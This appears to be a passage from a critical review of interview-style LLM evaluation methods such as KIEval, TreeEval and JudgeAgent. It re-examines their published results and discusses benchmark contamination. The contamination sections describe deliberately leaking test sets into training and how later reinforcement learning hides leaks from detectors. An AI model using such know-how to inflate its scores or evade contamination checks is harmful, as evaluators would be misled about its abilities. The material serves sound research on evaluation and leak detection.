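The candidate, GLM4-Flash, answered the seed question wrongly and failed every follow-up question that combined duodenal injury with closed abdominal injury. GPT-4.1 concluded that this combination was the gap in GLM4-Flash's knowledge and wrote advice. GLM4-Flash then answered the seed question correctly. When GPT-4.1 had only the answers to the benchmark questions, its advice was more general and didn't help.

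That is one chosen case, but Shi and colleagues also ran an ablation on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. They measured how many percentage points a candidate's accuracy rose when it answered the seed questions again with GPT-4.1's advice:

| Candidate | With the graph | With random passages instead | With no follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Flash | 12.73 | 8.50 | 6.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.47 | 6.39 | 4.85 |
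| Qwen3 | 4.67 | 3.86 | 1.30 |

For GLM4-Flash, the graph accounts for about two thirds of the benefit of the follow-up questions. For Qwen3 it accounts for only about a quarter, so most of the benefit comes from asking further questions at all, even ones based on random passages. If the runs are treated as independent, the gain from the graph is only about one standard error for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so the evidence for the graph is thin for those two and decent for GLM4-Flash, the weakest of the three candidates.

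The ablation measures the usefulness of the advice as well as the quality of the questions. GPT-4.1 has the correct answers when it writes the advice, and its instructions are to write advice that will make the candidate answer the same questions correctly. Some of the improvement could therefore come from hints about the answers. A second experiment suggests that such hints don't explain all of it. When Shi and colleagues gave GLM4-Flash advice from related questions only, its accuracy still rose by 7.1 points, compared with 9.1 points for advice from the questions themselves.

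The graph links two entities if they appear in the same document, even if the text doesn't describe how they are related. It also contains entities such as "male" and "2 years", which Shi and colleagues had to filter out of the second experiment. A walk through "2 years" could join passages that have nothing else in common, and the examiner might then invent a connection between them. Longer interviews also drift from the original topic, which is probably why the advice helped less on third-round questions. Shi and colleagues report no human check of the questions or answers that GPT-4.1 wrote.

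A graph with named relations would avoid some of these problems. *MedKGEval* (2025) is a multi-turn test in which the candidate plays a doctor and another model plays the patient. Its graph combines open medical resources with facts from expert-annotated datasets. Each fact is a named relation between two things, for example that a certain injury causes a certain symptom. A judge can check a claim against such a fact more easily than against two words that appear in the same document. But someone has to build the graph, which is harder in fields with fewer ready-made resources than medicine.

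### How often generated questions are wrong

An examiner that has a source may still use it incorrectly. The best measurements of this come from projects that used language models to write fixed question sets and had people check the drafts.

For *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025), experts checked 11,468 multiple-choice questions and found faults in 15% of them. About 7% had a faulty answer key, because the marked answer was wrong, several options were right, or none was. In *DisastQA* (2026), a test about disaster management, 15–20% of the drafts contained factual errors. People rewrote 30% of the open-ended questions but at least 80% of the model answers to them. Some of that rewriting was for completeness, and the procedure may have called for it anyway. Still, the gap suggests that writing a reliable answer is harder than writing a reasonable question. This is a problem for interviews,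 since most of their questions are open-ended.

Stricter checks reject even more. For *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long documents, 194 experts looked for the evidence behind each answer, and only 59% of 3,550 drafts passed. *KLEAR* (2026) rewrites Korean benchmark questions to require the same knowledge applied differently, and it kept 287 of 1,964 drafts. Its annotators first judged each question by itself, then compared it with the source material to see whether it still required the same knowledge. LLM-as-an-Interviewer could use a similar check for its rewrites.

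These rates aren't directly comparable, because a draft can fail for being unclear or off topic as well as wrong. Newer models presumably make fewer errors, but the rejection rates from 2026 show that checking is still worthwhile.

The longer an interview runs, the more likely it is to include a faulty question. If 10% of questions are faulty and the faults are independent, a five-round session has a 41% chance of containing at least one. At 3%, the chance is 14%. The makers of a fixed question set can remove faulty questions before the test, as all these projects did. The cybersecurity experts spent 672 hours checking theirs, or about three and a half minutes per question. An interview question that depends on what the candidate has just said can't be checked in advance.

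Automatic checks are fast enough to run during the interview. *YourBench* (2025) requires citations for its generated answers and uses software to search the source document for the cited text, allowing small differences in wording. This catches invented quotations but misses wrong conclusions drawn from real ones. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test on British public health guidance, uses a language model to filter out faulty questions. The filter is deliberately strict and rejects many good questions, which is acceptable because new drafts are easy to generate. An examiner could likewise draft several follow-ups and drop the doubtful ones. But a model is likely to rate hard questions as the most doubtful, so a strict filter could make the interview easier and bring back the blind spots of an examiner that asks only what it is sure of.

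### Breadth or checkable answers

Of the four sources, those that cover more topics make answers harder to check. An examiner working from memory can cover 1,000 domains, but nobody has checked the answers in them. A reference solution makes each missing fact easy to check, but limits the interview to what the solution contains. A body of texts falls between these two in breadth and ease of checking, but someone has to collect the texts and make sure they are accurate and up to date.

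A reference solution or a vetted set of texts is the better choice for a test that must rank candidates or certify knowledge in a field such as medicine, because a wrong answer key could penalise the best candidate. The examiner's own knowledge may be enough for a first look at where a model is weak, as long as a person checks the weaknesses the examiner reports.

Strict grounding also has a drawback specific to interviews. The most revealing follow-up questions often respond to something unexpected in the candidate's answer, like the claim about the North Pole. A prepared list of facts about the seasons might not include the pole's distance from the Sun, and an examiner restricted to that list could not question the claim. JudgeAgent has the same problem because its walk starts from the seed question rather than the candidate's answer.

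One way around this is to let the examiner ask freely and have the judge search a trusted collection for passages about the candidate's claim before scoring each answer. If the search found none, the round would be left out of the score. None of the four frameworks does this. It would add a search to every round, and the judge could still misread the passages, but it would no longer have to rely on memory alone to score answers to questions that couldn't be prepared in advance.

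## How the examiner chooses the next question

In KIEval, the examiner model chooses the next question, guided only by a prompt about challenging assumptions. Other frameworks give the examiner a rule for when to continue, what to ask about, or how hard to make the question. Such a rule affects the score because it determines which questions each candidate answers.

### Following up on right and wrong answers

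In Language-Model-as-an-Examiner, GPT-4 asks a follow-up question only if it has judged the first answer correct. Bai and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 answers with full marks and had GPT-4 write one follow-up to each. The method allows more rounds, but they stopped at one because of the cost. The rule suits a test of depth, since asking about the advantages of silicon is of little use if the candidate answered "copper" when the correct answer was silicon. However, this rule prevents the examiner from using follow-ups to investigate why an answer was wrong.

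Seven of the eight candidates got full marks less often in the second round than in the first, and for six of them Bai and colleagues call the drop notable. They conclude that these six did worse because the questions were more complicated. A change in the type of question could explain most of the drop, though. A follow-up to a factual answer usually asks for an explanation, and these six candidates were already bad at explaining in the first round. The third column of this table leaves out the first-round questions that only test memory, and weights the other two types by their share of the question set:

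| Candidate | First round, all questions (%) | First round, without memory questions (%) | Second round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 25.5 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 17.0 |
| GLM-130B | 33.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA 13B | 54.3 | 46.4 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 62.9 | 56.1 | 53.2 |

For every candidate except GLM-130B, the last two columns are within four points of each other. If few of the follow-ups were memory questions, then the follow-ups were about as hard as other questions that ask for an explanation. The drop also depends on which first-round score is used. The scores in the table come from prompts with five solved examples. Without those examples, the first-round scores are lower, and four of the six candidates did better in the second round than in the first.

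In LLM-as-an-Interviewer, the examiner asks follow-up questions after both right and wrong answers. When a candidate solves a MATH problem, the examiner asks for the reasoning behind a step. If the candidate's answer is still wrong after some feedback, the examiner classifies the error as a missing concept, a misreading or a miscalculation, and chooses a question for that type of error. For a missing concept, the examiner might ask what the Pythagorean theorem is. On DepthQA, the examiner asks about missing facts whether or not the first answer was right.

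Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 99% of the MATH follow-ups correctly after a success, but only 17% after a failure. GPT-3.5 scored 90% and 56% in the same two cases. Its higher score after failures doesn't show that it understands its mistakes better, because GPT-4o probably fails on harder problems. GPT-4o's overall score of 93% also implies that only about one in 14 of its follow-ups came after a failure. Kim and colleagues report the two cases separately, and they intend the follow-ups to explain a candidate's behaviour, not to compare candidates.

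Starting from the 80 first questions of MT-Bench, the examiner wrote 54 follow-ups that depended on the candidate's answer for GPT-4o and 44 for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 27 among MT-Bench's own fixed second questions. So even though the examiner read the answers, about a third to nearly half of its follow-ups didn't depend on them.

### TreeEval: going deeper after a tie

Li, Lan and Yang (2024), in *TreeEval*, put the same questions to two candidates and go deeper only where the two are hard to separate. The questions form a tree that grows from a starting topic:

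1. The program picks a topic, such as "technology and communication", and GPT-4 writes a question about it.
2. Both candidates answer. A judge model compares the answers twice, in opposite orders. If it prefers the same candidate both times, that candidate gets 2 points and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1.
3. After a tie, a language model extracts subtopics from both answers, and the program keeps three. It favours subtopics that are close to the current topic but different from one another.
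4. For each subtopic, GPT-4 drafts several questions. The program uses the one that fits the subtopic best and overlaps least with earlier questions.

In one tree, the draft question for "human-machine interaction" was about ethics, which an earlier question had already covered, so the program replaced it with a question about voice-activated systems.

A branch ends when a question has a clear winner, when one candidate dominates a group of sibling questions (those with the same parent), or when the branch reaches the maximum depth of three. With three subtopics per question, a tree can have at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 questions. The program asks all the questions at one depth before it goes deeper, so that it can apply the sibling rule. When Li and colleagues had it follow each branch to the end before starting the next, the average number of questions rose from 45 to 149.

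A tie can mean either that the answers were equally good or that the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. A judge that always chose the first answer would produce a tie on every question and the largest possible trees.

TreeEval also uses less of each answer than an interview like KIEval's. GPT-4 receives only the new topic and an instruction to write a question that needs no further context. In the invented session about the seasons, TreeEval might pick up "polar ice" as a topic, but it wouldn't follow up on the candidate's false claim about the distance to the pole.

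The final score is a weighted average over all the questions. The weight of a question is

w = (1/d) × t × s^0.4

Here d is the question's depth, and t is 1 if its topic came from the losing candidate's answer and 0.5 otherwise. The last factor, s = 1/(σ² + 1), is smaller when the sibling questions' scores vary more, because Li and colleagues see this variation as a sign of chance.

Li and colleagues write that a question is more important the farther it is from the starting topic, but the first factor, 1/d, makes it count less. Suppose two candidates tie on the first question, and candidate A then wins all three questions at depth two. If the other factors are equal, A scores 1.60 out of 2 with the printed formula, 1.75 with equal weights, and 1.86 with weights that rise with depth. The printed formula is easy to defend, since a win that comes only after a tie suggests a small advantage.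 Li and colleagues also make this point, right after saying that deeper questions matter more.

The second factor has a different problem, which is that deeper questions follow only from ties, so the parent question never has a loser. If the definition is taken literally, t would be 0.5 for every question and would not affect the normalised score. But the ranking changed when Li and colleagues removed this factor, so their program must define the loser in some other way, perhaps by the points scored so far.

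### How well TreeEval ranks models

Li and colleagues compared five models with Mistral 7B, their reference model, and ran each comparison three times. A comparison took about 45 questions on average. Xwin 13B, which was almost level with Mistral, needed 62, and Yi 34B, which was clearly better, needed 32. But WizardLM 13B, which lost by the widest margin, needed 45, so a bigger gap doesn't reliably mean a shorter test.

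TreeEval's ranking of the six models had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with that of AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers to fixed questions with a baseline model's answers. This was the highest correlation among the methods compared. The correlation was 0.71 for the original AlpacaEval, 0.61 for MT-Bench and 0.43 for MMLU. With only six models, these differences are small. TreeEval puts 13 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as AlpacaEval 2.0, and the original AlpacaEval does so for 11.

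The result also depends heavily on the reference model. Li and colleagues publish the scores for every pair, so anyone can redo the ranking with each of the other models as the reference:

| Reference model | Rank correlation with AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.77 |
| Yi 34B | 0.60 |
| Xwin 13B | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 33B | −0.03 |
| WizardLM 13B | −0.03 |

They reasonably chose Mistral because it was in the middle of public leaderboards, but it turned out to be the most favourable of the six. Averaging each model's scores against all the others uses the most data and gives 0.66, although three of the models then have almost the same score.

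Results from two further sets of models are inconclusive. For six stronger models, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between TreeEval and AlpacaEval 2.0, but the scores in their table give 0.77. A misprint in one AlpacaEval 2.0 score would explain the difference. For nine mostly weaker models, they report correlations with AlpacaEval 2.0 of 0.70 for TreeEval and 0.57 for MMLU, but the scores in the table give 0.88 and 0.93. By the table's scores, MMLU, an ordinary multiple-choice test, matched AlpacaEval 2.0 better than TreeEval did.

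The evidence for the weights is weak too. Removing one of the three factors lowers the correlation from 0.83 to between 0.71 and 0.77. With six models, a drop of 0.06 can come from two adjacent models swapping ranks. Choosing subtopics from the answers seems to matter more, since the correlation falls to 0.31 without that step.

Even a high correlation with AlpacaEval 2.0 would show only that TreeEval can reproduce an existing ranking with fewer questions, which would be useful because each question costs money. But both methods rely on a judge model, and if both judges favor, say, long answers, that will also make the rankings agree. Where the rankings disagree, as on Zephyr 7B, the correlation doesn't show which is right. Li and colleagues designed TreeEval to avoid the leaks that affect fixed questions, but AlpacaEval 2.0 has fixed questions. If leaks had distorted its ranking, a better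 test should produce a different one. A better check would be to compare TreeEval's results with human ratings of the same models, or to test it on models known to differ in one area of knowledge.

### JudgeAgent: adjusting the difficulty

JudgeAgent finds the material for a new question by walking through its graph of texts, and it sets the difficulty with a running score. A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is Easy, 1.5 if it is Medium and 2 if it is Hard. A wrong answer earns nothing. Questions without a difficulty label count as Medium. The program then calculates

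average = (E + 1.5M + 2H) / N

where E, M and H are the numbers of correct answers at each level and N is the number of questions so far. The next question is Easy if the average is at most 0.5, Medium if it is above 0.5 but at most 1, and Hard if it is above 1.

Shi and colleagues start each session with three seed questions. If these have no labels, one right answer gives an average of 0.5 and leads to an Easy question, two give 1.0 and lead to Medium, and three give 1.5 and lead to Hard. In the published algorithm, the program then asks one new question per round and recalculates the average each time. If a candidate answers all three seed questions correctly and then misses two Hard questions, its average falls to 1.125 after the first miss and 0.9 after the second, so the next question is Medium.

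Shi and colleagues limit a session to three rounds after the seed questions, which leaves the rule little room to work. The table shows the difficulty of the three new questions in the most extreme cases:

| Seed questions right | If all new answers are right | If all new answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Easy, Easy, Easy | Easy, Easy, Easy |
| 1 | Easy, Medium, Medium | Easy, Easy, Easy |
| 2 | Medium, Hard, Hard | Medium, Medium, Medium |
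| 3 | Hard, Hard, Hard | Hard, Hard, Medium |

The three seed questions therefore largely determine how hard the later questions are. A candidate that misses all three gets only Easy questions after that, however well it answers them, and one that gets a single seed question right never reaches Hard. This is partly deliberate, since Shi and colleagues wanted moving up to get harder the longer a candidate stays at one level. That makes sense in a long test, but in a session of six questions, one unlucky batch can hide what a candidate knows.

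The difficulty levels are only instructions to GPT-4.1, the examiner. An Easy question blanks out part of a passage, a Medium one tests understanding of a concept, and a Hard one requires several steps of reasoning. Calibrated adaptive tests estimate each question's difficulty from other test-takers' answers. The interview has no such data, so an Easy question about an obscure enzyme could be harder than a Hard one about a familiar disease.

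To see whether adapting the difficulty helps, Shi and colleagues replaced the rule with fixed difficulty instructions and again measured the gain in MedQA accuracy from GPT-4.1's advice:

| Candidate | Gain with adaptive difficulty (points) | Gain with fixed difficulty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Flash | 12.73 | 9.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.47 | 6.98 |
| Qwen3 | 4.67 | 4.23 |

For GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, the difference is about six questions out of 1,273, which could easily be chance. For GLM4-Flash it is 40 questions, which is decent evidence that the rule helps. This fits the table of difficulties. Qwen3 got 92% of the seed questions right, so most of its batches led straight to Hard and the rule had little to adjust.

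Each extra round of follow-up questions adds less than the one before. When GPT-4.1 answered questions about news articles from a dataset called MultiHop-RAG, the first round added 2.04 points to the gain in accuracy, the second 1.13, the third 0.71 and the last 0.23. Shi and colleagues chose three rounds for this reason. However, they measured how useful the advice was, and a tester who wants to find the limit of a candidate's knowledge might need more rounds, especially since the difficulty rises slowly.

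### Whether better answers prove a better diagnosis

Shi and colleagues validate JudgeAgent as a whole the same way they validate its parts, by measuring how much candidates improve on the seed questions after receiving suggestions. On MedQA, GPT-4.1 rose from 84.97% to 92.44%. It corrected wrong answers on 7.65% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on only 0.18%. All four candidates improved on all three datasets, by 3.6 to 12.7 points on MedQA, 6.4 to 14.7 on MultiHop-RAG and 1.0 to 3.6 on QuALITY, a reading test. Shi and colleagues conclude that JudgeAgent accurately identifies what a model doesn't know.

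The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because advice can be useful without an accurate diagnosis. A tutor with the answer key can raise a pupil's mark without knowing what the pupil has misunderstood. GPT-4.1 was in the same position, since it had the answer key when it wrote its suggestions.

GPT-4.1's own improvement suggests that it received hints. It was examiner, adviser and candidate at once, so the adviser couldn't supply from memory anything the candidate didn't already know. The extra information must have come from the answer key or the retrieved texts, unless GPT-4.1 reasoned better the second time. About two thirds of its gain remained without any follow-up questions, so most of the gain didn't depend on an interview.

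Shi and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two cross-checks. The first tested whether the suggestions also helped with the follow-up questions. The gains were similar to those on the seed questions, except in the weaker third round. This is weak evidence that the suggestions didn't contain hints, because GPT-4.1 also had the answers to the follow-up questions when it wrote the suggestions.

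The second check, which uses suggestions written for related questions, is better. GPT-4.1 kept 5.57 points of its 6.88-point gain, and GLM4-Flash also kept most of its gain, so hints about one particular answer can't explain all of the improvement. But two questions that share a concept may have closely related answers, so a hint for one could still reveal part of the answer to the other.

A second attempt doesn't seem to be enough by itself, and the content of the suggestions evidently matters too. When Shi and colleagues put nine seed questions in a batch instead of three, the suggestions became so scattered that accuracy fell below its starting level.

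It is not yet known whether GPT-4.1's suggestions fit the particular candidate or only the question. An easy test is to give each candidate the suggestions written for another, since all the candidates answer the same seed questions. If GLM4-Flash improves just as much with the suggestions written for Qwen3 as with its own, GPT-4.1 has given good advice about the questions. If its own suggestions help clearly more, the session has found something specific to GLM4-Flash. Until someone runs this test, JudgeAgent's gains are good evidence that its advice is useful but only modest evidence that its diagnosis is accurate.

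### Continuing until there is enough evidence

TreeEval and JudgeAgent both limit the depth of a session in advance. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead continues the session until it has enough evidence on each criterion. It tests characters in a life-simulation game, but the same rule would work for testing domain knowledge.

The game has a family of five. GPT-5.4-mini plays one member, the judge, and the others are the candidates. There are 32 criteria, such as whether a character comforts someone in distress or fetches the coffee it promised. For each criterion, the judge looks at the current scene, plans a situation that would test the character, brings it about by talking and acting, and watches what happens. It can stop once it has direct evidence from the character's behaviour and further probing seems unlikely to change the verdict. Otherwise it tries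 another approach. If time runs out, a separate step scores the character on whatever evidence there is, and can give a verdict of "insufficient".

Ryu and colleagues compared this active judge with two passive ones that could only read records of ordinary play. The active judge reached a pass or fail verdict in 92% of cases, and the passive judges did so in 56% and 54%. The gap was largest for conflicts, which seldom arise unprovoked. The active judge always reached a verdict on these, while the passive judges did so in about a fifth of cases.

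The active judge also agreed with human labels more often, in 70% of cases compared with 33% and 40% for the passive judges. Most of this advantage comes from reaching a verdict more often, because "insufficient" counted as a disagreement whenever the human label was pass or fail. Dividing agreement by coverage gives roughly 0.76 for the active judge and 0.74 for the better passive one, so the active judge's verdicts were hardly more reliable.

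Ryu and colleagues warn that a probe can contain its own answer. When the judge tests whether a character called Jiyeon protects a child, it must not tell the child that a knife is dangerous, because it would then be protecting the child in Jiyeon's place. It can tell Jiyeon that the child is reaching for the knife. A separate model call checks each probe for this kind of help before the judge uses it, and the judge may have to rewrite a probe up to six times.

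*TRACE BENCH* applies a similar rule to role-play, with a checklist drawn up before the conversation. The examiner plays an ordinary user and steers the conversation towards items that still lack evidence. It can end the session only when every item has a final status: completed, failed, or abandoned because the scene offers no natural way to test it.

To measure the benefit, the Kuaishou team took 95 published free conversations with M2, a model from MiniMax, and ran new sessions with the same model and roles. The free conversations were 102 messages long and covered 73.74% of the 1,112 requirements on the checklist. The new sessions covered 99.91% in at most 65 messages. M2 met 97% of the covered requirements in the free conversations but only 83% in the new sessions. The free conversations had mostly missed the requirements that M2 was likely to break.

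The team can also turn questions that exposed a failure into instructions for the examiner's next run. This should make the examiner better at finding known weaknesses, but it also changes the test between runs. A model that scores lower on the new version hasn't necessarily become worse.

A knowledge interview could use the facts in a reference solution as its checklist. The examiner would ask about each fact until the answers clearly showed whether the candidate knew it. This would cover the solution more evenly than KIEval's five rounds, in which the examiner may ask mostly about one point.

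The number of questions would then differ between candidates, which can bias the score if a single failure is decisive. In *TRACE BENCH*, an item that has failed stays failed. Suppose a candidate has a 5% chance of failing any one question about a fact it knows. After three questions about that fact, it has a 14% chance of having failed at least once, and after ten questions, 40%. A candidate whose vague answers lead to more questions would therefore be more likely to fail than an equally knowledgeable one that answers clearly. Setting the same maximum number of questions per fact for every candidate would limit this bias, and reporting failures per question alongside the verdicts would show how much of it remained.

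## Whether an interview exposes memorised answers

Yu and colleagues claim that a model gains nothing in a KIEval interview from having seen the test questions in training, and that high benchmark accuracy with a low interview score is a sign that it has seen them. Their main experiment supports the first claim fairly well, though only for one small model. It supports the second less well, because training on the test questions may also have made the model worse at conversation.

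### Training a model to cheat

The experiment started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which can continue a text but hasn't learned to chat. Yu and colleagues made three chat models from it. The clean control learned to chat from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Another model first read the ARC-Challenge test set as ordinary text and then had the same chat training, which imitates a leak in pre-training. For the last model, they put the test questions and answers into the format of chat training, which imitates a leak in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage of training. The table also includes Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B:

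| Model | ARC-Challenge accuracy | KIEval, overall | KIEval, coherence aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 52.8 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| Leak in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| Leak in pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 | 54.5 |
| Meta's chat version | 57.8 | 77.9 | 80.2 |

The leaks raised accuracy by 17 and 24 points. The larger gain brought the model within four points of Llama 2 70B, which is ten times its size. But the interview scores fell by 10 and 15 points, so the model with the highest accuracy did worst in the interviews.

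One reason the leaks didn't raise scores is that the answer to the seed question isn't scored. A memorised answer could still help indirectly, since a candidate that has picked the right option doesn't have to defend a wrong one, but the scores show no sign of this.

Yu and colleagues also simulated a leak of MT-Bench, which uses a judge too, by training the clean control further on the benchmark's 80 tasks with answers written by GPT-4. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10, while its ARC-Challenge accuracy barely changed and its KIEval score fell from 62.60 to 57.46. So having a judge read long answers doesn't stop a leak from inflating scores if the questions are fixed.

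### Poor knowledge or poor conversation

Yu and colleagues conclude that training on test sets helps a model memorise answers but doesn't give it knowledge it can apply elsewhere. That would explain why the leaked models did no better than the control, but not why they did so much worse. Memorising some answers shouldn't make a model lose the scientific knowledge that the control has.

The aspect scores suggest that the leaked models became worse at conversation. Coherence fell by 9 and 15 points, almost as much as the overall score. The model with the fine-tuning leak scored 72.8 for relevance and 57.7 for conciseness, and the one with the pre-training leak scored 65.6 and 49.0. On the same benchmark, all seven candidates in the main experiment scored at least 83.6 for relevance and 71.2 for conciseness. The judge gave the two leaked models almost the same accuracy ratings, 52.8 and 50.8,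 so the additional harm from the pre-training leak was mostly to relevance, coherence and conciseness.

The judge's reasons for stopping sessions early fit this explanation. Sessions with the leaked models were shorter, and Yu and colleagues report that these models tended to go off topic or keep repeating the same wrong claim. Such repetition can indicate poor knowledge, but it can also mean that a model has learned to give one short answer per question and no longer responds well to a new question.

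Chat training alone can change the interview score by more than the fine-tuning leak did. Meta's chat version and the clean control come from the same base model, and their benchmark accuracies are 5 points apart, but their interview scores are 11.6 points apart.

Worse conversation could even hide a benefit from the leaked material. If the memorised material added 5 points and the worse conversation took away 15, the score would fall by 10. The experiment shows that this way of cheating didn't raise the score, but not that leaked material is useless in an interview.

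A better experiment would leak only half of the test set and then interview the model on seed questions from both halves. If the training harmed the model's ability to converse, scores should fall about equally on both halves, while any effect of the memorised answers should appear mainly on the leaked half. A control model trained on the same number of multiple-choice questions from outside the test would also help.

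Contamination doesn't have to damage a model much. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, deliberately contaminated ten models and checked how well each could still predict ordinary text. This ability stayed stable, while accuracy on the leaked benchmarks rose in the vast majority of cases. Yu and colleagues report no such check, and a contaminated model that still converses well is a harder test for KIEval than the models they used.

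### Two scores for the same control

The clean control's KIEval score is 66.3 in the ARC-Challenge experiment and 62.60 in the MT-Bench experiment. Yu and colleagues use the same name for both controls and seem to mean the same model, but its accuracy also differs slightly, from 52.8 to 52.35, or about five questions out of 1,170. They may have trained the control twice or changed a setting between the experiments. The second KIEval score may also come from different seed questions, since they name ARC-Challenge only as the source of the accuracy figure.

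Meta's chat version has a similar discrepancy on ARC-Challenge, scoring 77.9 here and 74.4 in the main experiment. KIEval scores can therefore differ by about 3.5 points between apparently identical setups.

The drops of 10 and 15 points are well above the difference between the control's own two scores, although each comes from a single training run. The 5-point drop after the MT-Bench leak is not much larger than that difference, so it is safer to conclude only that training on MT-Bench didn't raise the KIEval score.

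### What other detectors miss

Yu and colleagues tried two existing ways of detecting a leak, both based on how well a model predicts the text of a question. The usual measure is loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. If the loss is much lower on test questions than on comparable questions outside the test, the model was probably trained on the test.

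Comparing the model's loss on training and test questions exposed the pre-training leak. Its average loss was 3.88 on ARC-Challenge's training questions and 2.02 on the leaked test questions, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 48 equally likely tokens and choosing among 8. But for the fine-tuning leak, the two losses were almost equal, at 4.05 and 3.95.

The other detector, Min-K% Prob, uses only the most surprising tokens in a text, because text the model was trained on should contain few big surprises. Its AUC is the probability that it rates a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random unleaked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.89 for the pre-training leak but only 0.54 for the fine-tuning leak, compared with 0.53 for the clean control.

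Yu and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the short answer, not the question. If so, the detectors analysed the wrong part of the text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, applied detectors to the model's own responses instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on half of the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked reasoning. Several simple detectors reached an AUC of about 0.73, and one that also uses knowledge of the training data reached 0.89. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods can't detect fine-tuning leaks is therefore too broad.

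However, further training can hide the evidence of a leak. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on leaked test data and briefly applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. The leak became harder to detect, but the model still scored an average of 5 points higher in accuracy than a clean model given the same further training. When they trained an advanced reasoning model on the leaked data as its final training step, nearly all detectors performed close to chance.

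Test questions can also leak through reinforcement learning itself. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found existing detectors close to guessing in this case too. Their own method, Self-Critique, works much like a follow-up question:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. It then sees its solution and a request for a different one.
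3. Software measures the model's uncertainty at each token of both solutions and compares the two patterns. If they are very similar, the method flags the problem as leaked.

The method relies on the idea that a model rewarded for one solution has trouble giving a different one, even when asked to. Tao and colleagues report that it improves AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods. This type of leak may matter less, since Wang and colleagues found that short reinforcement learning on test questions didn't raise scores significantly more than reinforcement learning on clean ones.

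A KIEval examiner could ask for a second solution too. The judge would see only the text, so it could check whether the method had really changed but not how certain the model was. This check would be cruder, but it would work for models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities.

### The suspicion about Yi 6B

Yu and colleagues propose using the gap between benchmark accuracy and interview score to detect contamination. They plot the two scores against each other and draw a regression line, which gives the expected interview score at each level of accuracy. A model far below the line does worse in interviews than its accuracy predicts. The model with the fine-tuning leak and Yi 6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, are both below the line.

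The case against Yi 6B is strongest on C-Eval, the Chinese benchmark. Its accuracy there is 71.5%, more than 20 points above any other candidate, but its interview score of 55.6 is only third. Leaving it out also changes the correlation between accuracy and interview score most on C-Eval:

| Benchmark | Correlation with Yi 6B | Correlation without Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.84 | 0.94 |
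| MMLU | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| HellaSwag | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| C-Eval | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| All results together | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On C-Eval, Yi 6B's interview score is 16 points below its accuracy, while the other six candidates' interview scores are 13 to 33 points above their accuracy. The model with the fine-tuning leak had a similar gap on ARC-Challenge, at 14 points below its accuracy. But Yi 6B's gap on ARC-Challenge is only 2 points, so if it did train on test questions, those questions most likely came from C-Eval.

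Yi 6B could combine high C-Eval accuracy with mediocre interviews without having memorised the answers, if it knows Chinese school and university subjects well but had poor chat training. It has the lowest MT-Bench score of the seven candidates, 4.86, and the second-lowest AlpacaEval score. Those tests use different questions from C-Eval, so a C-Eval leak wouldn't explain the low scores. 01.AI trained Yi on a lot of Chinese text, which could account for some of its lead on a Chinese test.

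Yu and colleagues say only that the result raises concern, which is fair. Used as a general detector of contamination, though, the gap can flag a clean model that converses badly and miss a contaminated one that converses well. With only seven candidates, the line is also uncertain, and some of them will always be below it. A large gap is a good reason to run a more direct check, such as asking the model to fill in blanked-out parts of test questions.

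### Rewriting the questions

Kim and colleagues tested whether rewriting the seed questions protects LLM-as-an-Interviewer from leaks. They trained seven versions each of two small models, OLMoE and Zephyr. The three clean versions of each model were trained on MATH's training questions, on GSM8K (a set of easier school problems), or on both. The other four were trained on the MATH test questions, alone or with other data. These are better controls than KIEval's, because two of the clean versions were trained on the same type of problem as the test.

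The table shows the average share of problems solved:

| Model | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, clean | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| OLMoE, leaked | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Zephyr, clean | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Zephyr, leaked | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The published averages for the leaked models seem to leave out the version trained on the test questions alone. Including it gives averages of 0.73 and 0.11 for OLMoE and 0.47 and 0.11 for Zephyr, which doesn't change the conclusion.

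Rewriting removed most of the advantage from the leak. OLMoE's lead shrank from 61 points to 7, and Zephyr's from 34 to 9. But the leaked models still solved more than twice as many problems as the clean ones for OLMoE, and about five times as many for Zephyr, so Kim and colleagues are generous in calling them comparable after rewriting. The remaining gap is unlikely to be luck, because all four leaked versions of each model beat all three clean ones.

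The remaining lead makes sense because a rewrite changes so little. In the rewritten cake problem, the old answer is now wrong, but a model that remembers multiplying 1.5 cups by 5 can use the same method to get 5y.

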